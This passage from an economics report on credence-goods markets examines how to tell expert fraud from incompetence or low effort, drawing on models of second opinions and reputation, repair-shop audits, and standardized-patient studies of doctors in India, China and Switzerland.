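Experts who were more generous in the separate test bought better signals. Insurance slightly reduced average precision, from 77.2 to 75.3 percent, and slightly raised the share of choices to buy no information, from 16 to 21 percent. Balafoutas and colleagues limit this conclusion to insurance that does not pay for the expert's diagnostic effort.

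### When clients cannot tell able experts from weak ones

Everyone in the laboratory knew how precise the signals were or could be, but clients outside it seldom know how good their expert is. Liu and colleagues examine a case in which the expert's ability is fixed and hidden, and diagnosis is free. The expert has no competitors and sets her own prices, and the client can see which treatment he gets.

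In the standard model's example, a cure is worth 10, the treatments cost 2 and 6, and half of all clients have the major problem. Suppose half the experts always diagnose correctly and the rest do so 55 percent of the time.

An able expert who follows her diagnosis produces a joint gain of 6 per client. A weak expert who follows hers produces 3.75, but would produce 4 by giving everyone the major treatment. She should therefore ignore her diagnoses unless they are right more than 60 percent of the time. The highest possible average gain in this market is 5 per client, reached when able experts follow their diagnoses and weak ones give everyone the major treatment.

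The market can instead settle on a worse arrangement in which every expert, able or weak, sells every client the major treatment for 10 and earns 4. An able expert could earn 6 by charging equal markups, with prices of 8 and 12, if clients believed she was able. But a weak expert could post the same prices at no extra cost, so clients cannot tell from the prices who is able. If they assume that anyone with an unusual price list is weak, they will not pay enough to make posting one worthwhile. Nobody then posts such a list, so clients never learn whether their assumption is right.

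| Experts in the market | Joint gain if everyone sells the major treatment | Best possible joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half able, the rest right 55% of the time | 4 | 5 |
| Nine in ten able, the rest right 55% of the time | 4 | 5.8 |
| Half able, the rest right 59% of the time | 4 | 5 |
| Half able, the rest right 70% of the time | This arrangement collapses | 5.25 |

If experts have stopped using their diagnoses, more skill brings no gain in the first three rows. Replacing most of the weak experts with able ones does not help, because the able ones also sell only the major treatment. A small improvement among the weak experts does not help either. A large improvement, to 70 percent, does help, because even an expert whom clients take for weak can then earn 4.5 by offering to follow her diagnosis, so some expert will do so. Liu and colleagues conclude that raising the minimum standard may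 do more good than adding excellent experts.

In the model, competition does not necessarily move a market out of an inefficient arrangement. Rival experts drive prices down to cost, but the same treatments can persist. Able and weak experts also earn the same as long as they charge the same prices, so nobody profits from becoming more skilled unless clients can see the improvement, for example through certification. An efficient arrangement is always possible, however, and the model does not predict which one a market will reach. Liu and colleagues offer no evidence that any actual market is stuck in the inefficient one.

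Weak experts can also make the opposite mistake and trust their tests too much. They might do this because they are overconfident, do not know that they are weak, or expect to have to justify their decisions in court. If every expert in the first row followed her diagnosis, the average gain would be 4.875, slightly below the best possible 5. A rule requiring every expert to act on her test results would therefore do harm where the tests are poor.

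A small fine for undertreatment can end the bad arrangement if somebody can verify the failure. Suppose the fine is 1 and an able expert offers the major treatment for 9.9 and the minor one for 6.2. She earns 3.9 on the major treatment and 4.2 on the minor one, or 4.05 on average, which is more than the 4 she earned before. A weak expert who copied her prices would sell only the major treatment and earn 3.9, because she would have to pay the fine too often if she sold the minor one. Clients no longer need to guess whether an expert is able, because they save 0.1 even if she is weak.

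Large fines are riskier because a weak expert can be sure of avoiding them only by giving everyone the major treatment. She may do this even when her diagnosis is good enough to be worth following.

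## Second opinions, price competition and reputation

A car owner who distrusts a garage usually goes to another one, compares prices or asks neighbours which mechanic they use, rather than going to court. These responses can make lying less profitable, but they do less to prevent honest mistakes and sometimes make honest mechanics less careful.

### Shopping around for an honest answer

*Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993) examines how clients can discipline experts by collecting several opinions. An expert who calls a minor problem major risks losing the job to one who tells the truth. But if clients believed every diagnosis, none would pay for a second one, and experts could lie safely. So if every expert sells both the minor and the major treatment and earns more on the major one, the market cannot be completely honest, however cheap a second visit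 is.

Clients' search among experts can instead lead experts to specialise. Some garages do only minor repairs and turn away any car that needs more. Such a garage gains nothing by calling a minor fault major, because it would lose the job. Owners try the minor-repair garage first and go to a more expensive one only if they are turned away.

Specialisation does not prevent honest mistakes. If the first garage mistakes a loose plug for a failed control unit, it sends the owner to a garage that profits from leaving the mistake uncorrected. Wolinsky also finds that when experts make diagnostic errors, one client's search harms others and tends to raise prices. This can happen when estimates are binding. Suppose every garage mistakes one major fault in ten for a minor one and must do the repair at the price it quoted. An owner with a major fault who visits three garages has a 27 percent chance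 of getting at least one quote that is too low, and he will take it. Garages then have to charge everyone more to cover their losses on these repairs.

Clients also tend to seek a second opinion only when the first diagnosis is serious. In an example from *Temporal Differentiation and the Market for Second Opinions*, a patient with a headache goes home reassured if the neurologist recommends a minor cure, but looks for another specialist if the neurologist recommends serious surgery. If half of all clients have a major problem and diagnoses are right 80 percent of the time, then out of every hundred clients, ten are wrongly told their problem is major and ten are wrongly told it is minor. Those told it is major have a reason to ask someone else, while those told it is minor discover the mistake only when the treatment fails.

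More accurate diagnosis does not necessarily reduce the number of wrong recommendations. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, study experts who can both lie and make mistakes. If the experts' only mistake is to take minor problems for major ones, better diagnosis may lead to more fraud, while clients search as much as before.

Better diagnostic tests may leave experts more room to lie. Suppose clients start checking more often once more than 30 in 100 people with a minor problem are told it is major. If honest mistakes account for 20 of those 30, experts can tell 10 lies without prompting more checks. If a better test cuts the mistakes to 10, they can tell 20. Clients then receive as much wrong advice as before, but more of it is deliberate. Baumann and Rasch find that the effects are harder to predict when experts can also miss major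 problems.

The evidence on second opinions is mixed, even when the concern is dishonesty. *Determinants of Human Cooperation* (Schneider, 2017) reviews laboratory work in which overtreatment fell when clients could get a second opinion, although they sought fewer than theory predicted. But *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein) reports four experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. The bias grew if they knew the second opinion was poor and shrank if they knew it was good and easy to get. *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment on computer repairs in which revealing another expert's opinion neither increased the share of successful repairs nor lowered the average price.

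### Waiting for two experts to agree

In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, experts are careful only because clients might compare opinions. An expert who makes no effort to diagnose the client's problem gets it wrong. The client's need can be any point on a line, and only the matching service is worth anything to him. He can visit as many experts as he likes but pays for each visit.

A client who decides to buy can sensibly either accept the first recommendation or keep consulting experts until two recommend the same thing. If every client accepted the first recommendation, experts would sell just as much by guessing, so none would diagnose carefully. Every expert would diagnose carefully if all clients waited for a match and the service was profitable enough, but clients could then save money by trusting the first expert. The market can therefore work only if some clients seek a second opinion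 and some diagnoses are careless.

Schneider restates the model in a form that makes the outcome easy to calculate. Suppose all experts are equally able, the right service is worth 13 and costs the client 5, and each visit costs him 2.2. A careful diagnosis costs the expert 1. If a share z of diagnoses is correct, a client who buys at once gains 13z − 5 − 2.2 on average. One who waits for a match needs 2/z visits and gains 13 − 5 − 2.2 × 2/z. The two strategies are equally good when z is 0.64. (They are also equally good at 0.53, but then both lose money.)

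A careful diagnosis brings an expert extra sales only from clients who compare diagnoses. On average she makes half of those sales, and the expert whose diagnosis matches hers makes the other half, so she earns 2.5 from care per comparing visitor. This covers the cost of care, which is 1, when 40 percent of her visitors are comparing. Because clients who compare make about three visits each, only 18 percent of all clients need to compare.

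Clients who compare always get the right service. The other 82 percent buy at once, and more than a third of them get the wrong service, even though no expert has misreported a diagnosis.

### How price competition reduces effort

When experts set their own prices, a diagnosis fee still gives them no reason to take care, and competition drives it to zero. So far, this helps clients by making it cheaper to compare opinions. If a visit costs only 0.2 in travel and time, the model allows a market in which 98 percent of diagnoses are correct.

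Competition over the price of the service prevents that outcome. A client with two matching diagnoses buys from the cheaper expert, so an expert who charges slightly less gets all of those sales instead of half. Clients may suspect that a cheaper expert takes less care, but when diagnoses are nearly always right, the saving is worth the risk, so every expert has a reason to undercut the others.

Price cuts stop attracting clients only when diagnoses are so unreliable that the loss of care outweighs the saving. In the example, this happens when 3 percent of diagnoses are correct. Finding two matching diagnoses would then take 64 visits and cost 12.8, almost the whole value of the right service, so clients don't consult an expert at all. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (1998), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition: Inefficiency in the Market for Expert Advice*, likewise find that in some versions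 of their market nobody gains from trade.

A regulator can prevent the undercutting by fixing the price of the service. The price must be at least twice the cost of a careful diagnosis, because a careful expert makes only half of the sales to clients who compare. Even then the good outcome isn't certain, because the market can stay closed if experts expect clients not to compare and clients expect experts not to take care.

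In the standard model, by contrast, competition pushes experts towards equal markups and so towards honesty. Price competition can therefore reduce both fraud and the effort experts put into diagnosis. Whether to limit it depends on whether fraud or careless diagnosis is the worse problem in a given trade. Fixing prices doesn't prevent errors by a mechanic who inspects a car carefully but lacks the skill to identify the fault.

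### What agreement is worth

Comparing opinions works so well in this model because the number of possible needs is unlimited, so two careless experts will almost never name the same wrong service. A match therefore proves that both are right.

Many questions have only two answers, such as whether the control unit has failed. Suppose two mechanics are each right 80 percent of the time. The table shows the results for a hundred cases if their errors are independent, if the second mechanic simply makes the same judgement as the first in half of them, and if she always does.

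| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94% |
| Shared in half of all cases | 72 | 12 | 16 | 86% |
| Fully shared | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

The more two mechanics' errors overlap, the more often their diagnoses agree and the less the owner learns from the agreement. If they make all the same errors, the second diagnosis always matches the first, which reassures the owner but gives him no new information for the money he paid.

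Agreement between two mechanics is more reliable when there are more possible answers, provided their mistakes are spread among them. With four possible faults, independent errors and equally likely wrong answers, agreement would be right 98 percent of the time. But mechanics make some mistakes more often than others. Two who read the same fault code, and both know that the control unit usually fails on this model, can easily miss the same loose plug. AI models can share errors too. A second opinion is worth more if the second mechanic has not heard the first one's answer and runs a different test, such as the long drive.

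The two garages can also tell the same lie without colluding. If both earn more on a new control unit, both may recommend one to an owner who needs only a clean plug.

When diagnoses disagree, at least one is wrong, but the client cannot tell which. The majority view of three such mechanics would be right 90 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but the client would have to pay for three diagnoses.

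### Skill and prices in the laboratory

Schneider and Bizer (2017), in *Expert qualification in markets for expert services*, tested these ideas with 360 participants. Each market had four clients and four experts, who traded for 15 rounds. A client's problem was a number between 0.00 and 1.00, and the values and costs were the same as in the example above. Less skilled experts were always right if they paid for effort and always wrong otherwise. Skilled experts were right half the time even without effort. Clients knew from the instructions that two matching diagnoses were certainly correct, so the experiment did not test what happens when experts make the same error.

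In half of the markets, prices were fixed at 2 for a diagnosis and 5 for the service. In the others, experts chose their own. Either one or three of the four experts were skilled.

| Result | One skilled expert, fixed prices | One skilled expert, free prices | Three skilled experts, fixed prices | Three skilled experts, free prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a diagnosis was correct | 74% | 67% | 79% | 73% |
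| Clients who bought after one diagnosis | 14% | 23% | 16% | 30% |
| Problems solved | 76% | 82% | 87% | 81% |
| Purchased services that were wrong | 7% | 10% | 5% | 14% |

Clients were far more suspicious than the theory predicted. In the markets with one skilled expert and fixed prices, 82 percent were expected to buy after one diagnosis, but only 14 percent did, and 68 percent searched for a matching diagnosis. They spent more on visits, but only 7 percent of their purchases were the wrong service, compared with a predicted 30 percent.

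In the same markets, skilled experts chose to make an effort in 45 percent of cases and less skilled experts in 74 percent. Skilled experts were right half the time without trying, so their diagnoses would have been correct about 72 percent of the time, slightly less often than those of less skilled experts. Because the skilled experts used their skill to save effort, clients would have gained nothing from being able to identify them.

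More than 90 percent of clients still bought under free prices, although the model had predicted that the market would collapse at these parameter values. Where one expert was skilled, free prices made diagnoses less accurate, but more clients bought and the share of problems solved did not fall. Where three were skilled, free prices reduced the share of problems solved and nearly tripled the share of wrong purchases, though the statistical evidence for these changes is fairly weak. Training more experts increased the share of problems solved only when prices were fixed. Price competition tended to reduce the care experts took, but much less than the model implies, partly because clients kept checking.

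A client can also collect information before he sees an expert. In *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts*, Agarwal, Liu and Prasad compare clients who could do their own research beforehand, clients who could get a second opinion after the diagnosis, and clients who could do neither. Markets with prior research were more efficient than the other two, and their experts made more effort. Clients also preferred research to second opinions, and efficiency rose further when research was cheaper. These results are encouraging about shirking but less informative about experts who try hard and fail, because the experts' hidden choice in these experiments was how much effort to make.

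### What a good reputation rewards

*Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1991), the working paper behind Wolinsky's article, predicts that clients will seek second opinions where diagnoses are cheap and accurate. It predicts that reputation will have to discipline experts where diagnoses are expensive or often mistaken.

Reputation can deter an expert who wants repeat business from cheating. Fong, Liu and Meng (2018), in *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets*, model clients who monitor an expert's honesty by sometimes refusing her services. But a car owner who refuses a major repair and finds that the car runs well without it can't tell whether the mechanic lied or made an honest mistake. If he never returns, he punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a lie.

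Clients usually see even less than that. If a careful expert is again right 80 percent of the time and half of her clients have a major problem, ten in a hundred will come back angry because she undertreated them. A colleague who gives everyone the major treatment without examining them overtreats fifty people but has no failures, so anyone comparing their ratings would choose the colleague.

Clients may also reward confidence. An owner who cannot follow a mechanic's reasoning can still notice how sure she sounds. If she says the fault might be in the plug or the unit and she needs an hour's drive to find out, he may prefer someone who names the part at once. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) cites studies in which patients and other doctors thought less of physicians who relied on diagnostic aids. An able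 expert may therefore avoid a useful aid to look able. The paper also cites Dai and Singh (2020) for this concern.

Erlei and Meub tested this with 300 participants, in groups of three experts and three clients. Two experts in each group diagnosed correctly half the time and the third 75 percent of the time. Clients could recognise each expert from round to round but never learned her ability. After ten rounds, experts could pay to raise their accuracy to 90 percent. In some groups they paid to improve their own skill, and in others they paid to rent an algorithmic aid, which they could ignore. Clients saw who had paid and were charged 10 more per treatment.

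Able and weak experts were equally likely to pay for skill, but able experts were much less likely to rent the aid. The same gap appeared in a second experiment, where it came from able experts who thought clients would see the aid as a sign of low ability. The gap disappeared when only one round remained and experts had no future reputation to protect.

Avoiding the aid did little harm at these prices. With equal markups and an expert who followed her diagnosis, a weak expert's client would have gained about 17 from the aid after paying the surcharge, on a cure worth 150, and an able expert's client would have gained 0.2. Avoiding the aid would harm clients more if it corrected mistakes that able experts also make. Experts who invested in better diagnosis also tended to switch to price lists that made undertreatment more profitable, so renting the aid was not a sure sign of good service.

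## Telling incompetence from overcharging in repair markets

A bill does not show whether the mechanic lied, so some researchers create the fault themselves. They disable one part of a car or computer in good condition and take it to many repair shops with the same story. Because they know which repair it needs, they can count missed faults, unnecessary repairs and charges for work that nobody did. Between 1973 and 1975, investigators in eight American states took 200 vehicles with known faults to repair shops. Forty percent of the shops charged for unnecessary repairs, and 10 percent charged for work they had not done.

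Researchers who plant a fault can show that a mechanic's advice was wrong, but not what the mechanic believed. A charge for work that nobody did comes closest to proof of fraud, but even that could be a clerical error. To learn more, researchers need a pattern across many visits. They can check whether the errors tend to earn the expert money, change what the expert stands to gain while skill stays the same, or compare experts of different skill who stand to gain the same amount, though each of these methods can lead to the wrong conclusion.

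### Whether the errors pay

A mechanic who lies for profit gives false diagnoses that earn her money, while one who is careless or bad at the job should also miss needed repairs that she could have sold.

The Cornell economist Henry Schneider published the best-known car repair study, *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, in 2012. He loosened the battery cable of a used Subaru, drained some of its coolant and took it to 40 garages. According to Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), he used a memorised script to tell every garage that the car sometimes failed to start and to ask for a thorough inspection.

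Thirteen garages did not mention the cable, and twenty-nine did not mention the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended costly repairs that the car plainly did not need, such as a new battery or starter motor.

Fraud is a poor explanation for why 29 mechanics did not mention the low coolant, because a garage can charge for a top-up and for finding the leak only if it reports the problem. Checking the level takes little skill, so most of them probably shirked by not looking. Erlei and Meub put undertreatment in Schneider's study at around 75 percent, which is close to the share of garages that missed the low coolant, but only a third missed the fault Schneider had complained about.

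The ten costly recommendations are harder to interpret. They favour the garage, as lies would, but almost any honest mistake about this car would too, because tightening a cable is about the cheapest repair there is. Suppose all mechanics are honest and diagnose minor and major faults correctly 80 percent of the time. An investigator who plants a hundred minor faults will record twenty unnecessary major repairs and no undertreatment. To find out whether mechanics err more often in the profitable direction, he would have to plant major faults as well.

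A mechanic who replaces a battery when the real fault is a loose cable may never discover the mistake, because fitting the new battery also means refastening the cable. Fitting a new control unit can fix a loose plug in the same way.

Habit can also produce profitable errors. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment in which professional car mechanics were more likely than other participants to provide unnecessary services. They suggest that the mechanics may have been following rules of thumb from their training. An error that loses a sale doesn't prove good faith either, because skipping an inspection saves time, and a neglected fault may bring the client back with a bigger one.

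The Automobile Protection Association, a Canadian consumer group, has run similar tests with a loose battery cable. In one, which CTV News reported, 19 randomly selected garages each inspected one of two cars that were otherwise in perfect condition. Six found and tightened the cable. Four missed it but did no unnecessary work, so they gained nothing from the mistake except perhaps some time. The other nine recommended or did unnecessary work and could have been lying or mistaken.

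In a larger test, according to Auto Service World, 25 of 51 shops passed, 11 failed to correct the problem and 15 charged for unnecessary work. The bills ranged from nothing to $1,240. These are probably the 51 visits that Schneider combined with his own. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) reports that Schneider found charges for work not done in three of 51 visits. Those charges averaged $32 and together made up 2 percent of all charges.

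That 2 percent is the only part of the loss in Schneider's study that is almost certainly fraud. The missed coolant is almost certainly error or shirking. Unnecessary repairs account for most of the wasted money, and they could be fraud, error or shirking. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that these made up more than half of all repairs by the garages.

### Changing the motive

A mechanic's skill is the same from one client to the next, so if her advice changes when she stands to gain more from a wrong answer, incompetence cannot explain the change.

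Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in a survey of experiments on credence goods, describe 348 taxi rides in Athens that they and Balafoutas arranged in groups of three. The passengers in each group took the same route at almost the same time. One behaved like a local, another said in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said so in English. Drivers overcharged 23 percent of the English speakers and 6 percent of the Greek speakers. The drivers knew the tariff equally well in every case, so honest mistakes cannot account for the 17-percentage-point gap, though mistakes could account for some of the remaining 6 percent.

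Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) applied the same idea to computer repairs in Austria, in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*. Repairs cost about 70 euros on average, and over 80 percent more when the customer mentioned that an insurer would reimburse the bill. The University of Cologne, where Sutter held a chair, attributed the increase to unnecessary replacement of parts and overstated working hours. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer attribute most of it to overstated hours and cite similar evidence from Germany.

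Lack of skill should raise insured and uninsured customers' bills equally, so about 56 of the roughly 126 euros on an insured customer's bill, or 44 percent, came from the shops' response to insurance. The other 70 euros may also include errors and lies, but it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much of either.

Even the 56 euros may not all be fraud. A technician who is unsure about a part might replace it because the customer will not have to pay, and believe she is doing him a favour. That would not excuse billing for hours she never worked, although she might have spent longer testing an insured computer. When the researchers later asked 15 repair shops why insured customers paid more, most chose the answer that such customers care less about costs. This helps explain why shops can charge more, but it does not show whether they believe the extra work is necessary.

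Schneider also varied whether he or another researcher appeared to be a one-time customer or someone who might come back. If garages gave bad advice for a quick profit, they should have treated potential repeat customers better, but he found no significant improvement.

This result is weaker evidence of honest error than it seems. If he made 20 visits in each role, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the 5 percent level even if one-time customers had received eight of the ten costly recommendations and likely regulars only two. Rasch and Waibel add that the prospect of repeat business did affect the diagnosis fee, which suggests that garages noticed the difference between the two roles. Garages may have been unable to diagnose more accurately even when they wanted to keep a customer, or they may have adjusted only the fee because customers can see it but cannot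 judge the advice.

Garages with more spare capacity were more likely to recommend a repair. An idle garage has more reason to invent work, but its mechanics also have more time to find real faults.

In *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships*, Jackson and Schneider (2013) followed the same mechanics before and after a pay change, using five years of records from 11 shops in an American repair chain. Most mechanics on commission received between 14 and 20 percent of the revenue they generated. An increase of one percentage point in a mechanic's commission raised that revenue by 11.7 percent. The increase came from more expensive repairs rather than from more repairs or longer hours.

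The mechanics' skill had not changed, so the higher commission probably changed what they recommended. But nobody had planted the faults, so nobody knew which repairs the cars needed. The mechanics may have started selling unnecessary brake jobs, or looking for expensive faults they used to overlook. The firm also did not choose at random whose commission to raise, although Jackson and Schneider ran several checks for bias this might have caused.

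This kind of inference fails when whatever changes the expert's motive also changes what she believes about the fault. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter faced this problem in a later study of computer repairs, *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023). Customers who told the shop what they thought was wrong with the computer paid more on average than customers who offered no diagnosis. Resnick, in *Why Customers Who 'Already Know What's Wrong' Pay More*, a column for the repair trade, reports that customers who guessed wrong fared worst.

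When a customer guesses wrongly what the fault is, a dishonest technician can infer that the customer will probably not recognise an unnecessary repair. The wrong guess can also mislead an honest technician, who may start with the part the customer named, or replace it because the customer seems to be asking for that. Both fraud and error would raise the bill, so the extra cost cannot be divided between them. An owner would do better to describe the symptoms without suggesting a cause.

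### Comparing skilled and less skilled garages

If wrong advice comes from incompetence, skilled experts should give less of it than unskilled ones who charge the same prices. In a laboratory, researchers can control both skill and prices. In the field, they have to measure skill, which may be related to the motive to cheat.

Rasch and Waibel used tests that the German automobile club ADAC carried out in 2006 and from 2008 to 2010. Club members lent cars that were due for an inspection, and experts planted five faults in each, usually a dead licence-plate lamp, low pressure in the spare tyre, a loose exhaust, low coolant and a misaligned headlight. All of these were on the carmakers' inspection lists. Rasch and Waibel measured a garage's competence by the number of faults it found, and counted billing for a repair it had not done as overcharging.

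Six of the 134 garages in Rasch and Waibel's sample overcharged. Those six found an average of 3.0 of the five faults, compared with 4.3 for the others. After controlling for local competition, financial trouble and closeness to a motorway, Rasch and Waibel estimated that the probability of overcharging was 4.1 percentage points lower for each additional fault a garage found.

Less competent garages seem more likely to send false bills, but six cases are very few. Three of the six found four faults, about as many as the average garage, and most of the gap in faults found comes from two others that found only one and two. In the published version, Rasch and Waibel (2018) make competition their main finding and control for competence.

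The reason for the link is also unclear. Rasch and Waibel's explanation is that competent garages have less motive to overcharge. They do small jobs at lower cost and so earn more from them, which gives them more to lose if an exaggerated diagnosis drives the client away. Garages in financial trouble also tended to find fewer faults, so a need for money may explain some of the apparent effect of incompetence. The overcharging may also have been an error, since a badly organised workshop could both overlook a loose exhaust and bill for a lamp that nobody had replaced. Rasch and Waibel acknowledge that they cannot distinguish intended from unintended overcharging, and assume that garages know what they are billing for.

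Missed faults were far more common than false bills. Rasch and Waibel's averages imply that the garages missed 102 of the 670 planted faults, and that 90 of those misses were at garages that did not overcharge. A garage that overlooks a fault loses the chance to charge for fixing it, so these misses look like error or shirking. Most of the six false bills are probably fraud, but they do not measure all the fraud in the sample. The data do not show whether a garage billed for a more expensive repair than it performed, and Rasch and Waibel did not study unnecessary repairs.

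German garages found about 85 percent of the planted faults, but only 11 of Schneider's 40 garages mentioned the low coolant. The difference may have more to do with routine than with skill. The German mechanics were working through a standard inspection list, while Schneider's mechanics had a specific complaint and a vague request to look over the rest of the car. Evidence from the repair chain that Jackson and Schneider studied offers some support for this. When managers asked mechanics to fill in inspection checklists and collected them, revenue rose by 20 percent, and the mechanics did more repairs and worked longer hours. Many had probably been missing faults they knew how to find, though again nobody could confirm that the cars needed the extra repairs.

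Clients choosing a garage may not need to know why some shops do better than others. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter's 2023 study found that online ratings helped customers identify computer repairers who did appropriate work at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filter out untrustworthy reviews. Customers could not tell from the ratings whether those repairers were more honest or more skilled than the rest.

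## Telling ignorance, low effort and profit apart in medical care

Medical researchers can observe both what a doctor does and what she is capable of, whereas a researcher who takes a sabotaged car to a garage sees only what the mechanic does. They send each doctor a trained actor with the same rehearsed symptoms, and the actor reports what the doctor asked, concluded and prescribed. Some weeks later they return openly and test the same doctors on the same case, which shows whether a doctor who treated the actor wrongly knew what to do.

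Health researchers call the difference between the two results the know-do gap. Suppose 30 of 100 doctors order the right test for an actor with signs of tuberculosis, and 75 of the same 100 order it in the test case. The gap is 45 percentage points. Training might help the 25 who got the test case wrong, but the 45 who knew the answer and did not act on it need something else.

*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* found gaps this wide for tuberculosis. Doctors and other health workers in China used a chest X-ray or sputum test 47 percentage points more often in the test case than with the actor. In Delhi the difference was 62 points. *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan and colleagues, 2015) found the same problem in rural India for children with diarrhoea or pneumonia.

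Ignorance sometimes accounts for more failures than the know-do gap. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* covers the same two illnesses in Ethiopia. Of every hundred health workers, 36 knew the signs of pneumonia well and 20 checked for them, so ignorance accounted for 64 failures and the know-do gap for 16. For diarrhoea, 62 had good knowledge and 40 put it into practice.

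A know-do gap can have several causes. A doctor may skip questions to save time, sell whatever earns her the most, prescribe what she thinks the patient wants, or have no X-ray machine. The test case is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a bored doctor may answer it carelessly and appear to know less than she does.

### The same doctor in two clinics

Das, Holla and colleagues (2016), in *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, compared the same doctors in their public and private clinics. They sent actors portraying one of three illnesses to rural health workers in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, where some doctors work in a public clinic and also see private patients. These doctors did better on every measure of quality in their private clinics.

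A doctor has the same training in her public clinic as in her private one, so ignorance cannot explain the difference in her care. The most likely explanation is that she makes more effort where her income depends on her patients, though the two clinics may also differ in equipment or queues.

Effort also seems to have made up for a lack of training. Most of the private providers had no medical qualifications, but they completed more of a checklist of essential questions and examinations than public providers did, and recommended the correct treatment just as often.

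In the private market, providers who charged more were more thorough and more often right, but they also gave more unnecessary treatments. Profit explains only part of this, because unnecessary treatment was common in public clinics too. Across both sectors, 70 percent of providers gave some.

In the laboratory markets described earlier, skilled experts used their skill to save effort. By contrast, Das and Hammer (2007) found that among practising doctors in India, the more competent ones also tried harder. If that holds elsewhere, a patient who finds a skilled doctor may also get a careful one.

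### What providers think patients want

Many Indian providers know that oral rehydration salts are a cheap and effective treatment for childhood diarrhoea but do not prescribe them. In *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) tested three explanations for this in the states of Bihar and Karnataka.

When patients expressed a preference for the salts, prescribing rose by 27 percentage points. Keeping providers stocked raised the share who supplied the salts by 7 points. Removing the profit from selling medicines made no difference on average, but it raised prescribing at pharmacies by 9 points.

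How much of the problem each barrier explains depends on both the size of its effect and how common it is. If an empty shelf cut prescribing by 40 percentage points but only one provider in twenty had run out, restocking them all would raise prescribing by just 2 points overall. Wagner and colleagues therefore combined their experimental results with estimates of how common each barrier was, partly from surveys of real patients leaving the clinic. They attribute 42 percent of the missing prescriptions to providers' belief that patients do not want the salts, 6 percent to empty shelves and 5 percent to profit, which leaves almost half unexplained.

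A provider may know exactly what is wrong with a child and how to treat it, yet misjudge what the parent wants. This is an honest error about the client rather than the illness, and neither medical training nor a change in the provider's pay would correct it.

The parent can correct it by asking for the salts. Computer owners who told a repair shop what they thought was wrong paid more, especially if they guessed wrong, but a parent who asks for the salts names the right treatment. Asking for a treatment works only if the client already knows the right one, and for most credence goods clients don't.

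### Antibiotics in rural China

Recognising diarrhoea takes no skill, so a study of rehydration salts reveals little about diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Ability and Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions*, Xue, Shi and colleagues (2019) chose cases that were harder to diagnose and added a third step to the usual two.

Researchers drew a random sample of 209 township health centres and 139 village clinics in three Chinese provinces. Actors posing as patients described the symptoms of tuberculosis, of angina, or of a viral stomach infection in a child who had stayed at home. None of the three cases called for antibiotics, because Chinese guidelines require doctors to confirm tuberculosis before treating it and the other two conditions are not bacterial. Two to three weeks later, the same doctors worked through the same case as a test. The researchers then told those who had reached the wrong diagnosis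 the right one, and asked again how they would treat the patient.

| Situation | Doctors prescribing antibiotics | Likely reason for the drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Visit by an actor | 42% | |
| Test case, doctor makes the diagnosis | 30% | Profit, haste, or a belief that the patient wants antibiotics no longer affects the choice |
| Test case, doctor knows the correct diagnosis | 10% | Doctor no longer has to diagnose |

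Out of every 42 unnecessary prescriptions, 12 came from doctors not acting on what they knew, 20 from poor diagnosis, and 10 from doctors not knowing that the illness does not require antibiotics. Only 34 percent of diagnoses in the test cases were correct.

Many of these doctors were probably using antibiotics as insurance, like the laboratory experts who chose the major treatment when they distrusted their signal. When they had to diagnose the test cases themselves, 91 percent of those who prescribed an antibiotic chose a broad-spectrum one, which works against many kinds of bacteria. The share was 53 percent when they knew the diagnosis.

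Differences in prescribing between illnesses also suggest that doctors were uncertain. They gave antibiotics to 64 percent of the actors with signs of tuberculosis, whose cough and fever could easily have been a bacterial infection, but to only 11 percent of those with chest pain. An honest doctor is more likely to prescribe antibiotics by mistake for a cough, but a dishonest one would also find them easier to justify for a cough than for chest pain.

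The division into 12, 20 and 10 is approximate. A doctor who learns that her diagnosis was wrong may suspect that her prescription was wrong too, so the last step may overstate the role of diagnosis. Some of the 20 may also reflect low effort. The most thorough doctors, who completed 60 percent of the recommended questions and examinations, prescribed antibiotics 10 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the least thorough. Doctors who skipped questions may not have known what to ask or may not have made the effort. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may prescribe antibiotics to save themselves work.

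Misdiagnosis cannot explain all the overuse of antibiotics in China. *Overuse of antibiotics for the common cold* (2015) compares what doctors in Shandong province said with what they and their colleagues prescribed. Almost all said they would not use antibiotics for a cold, but more than half of the prescriptions for colds at their institutions included an antibiotic. Those patients had been correctly diagnosed. At the time, doctors could profit from each drug they prescribed.

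### One patient and 180 dentists

The Swiss dentists mentioned at the start of this report all examined the same man. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, found that 28 percent of the dentists recommended treatment he did not need. The researchers' 2017 working paper gives details that count both for and against fraud as the explanation.

The man had a spot of decay that had not gone deeper than the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a spot, and the researchers' four dental advisers independently agreed. They also thought the decay was so easy to diagnose that there was hardly any room for error. Every dentist saw the same X-ray. The unnecessary fillings would have cost the man 535 Swiss francs on average.

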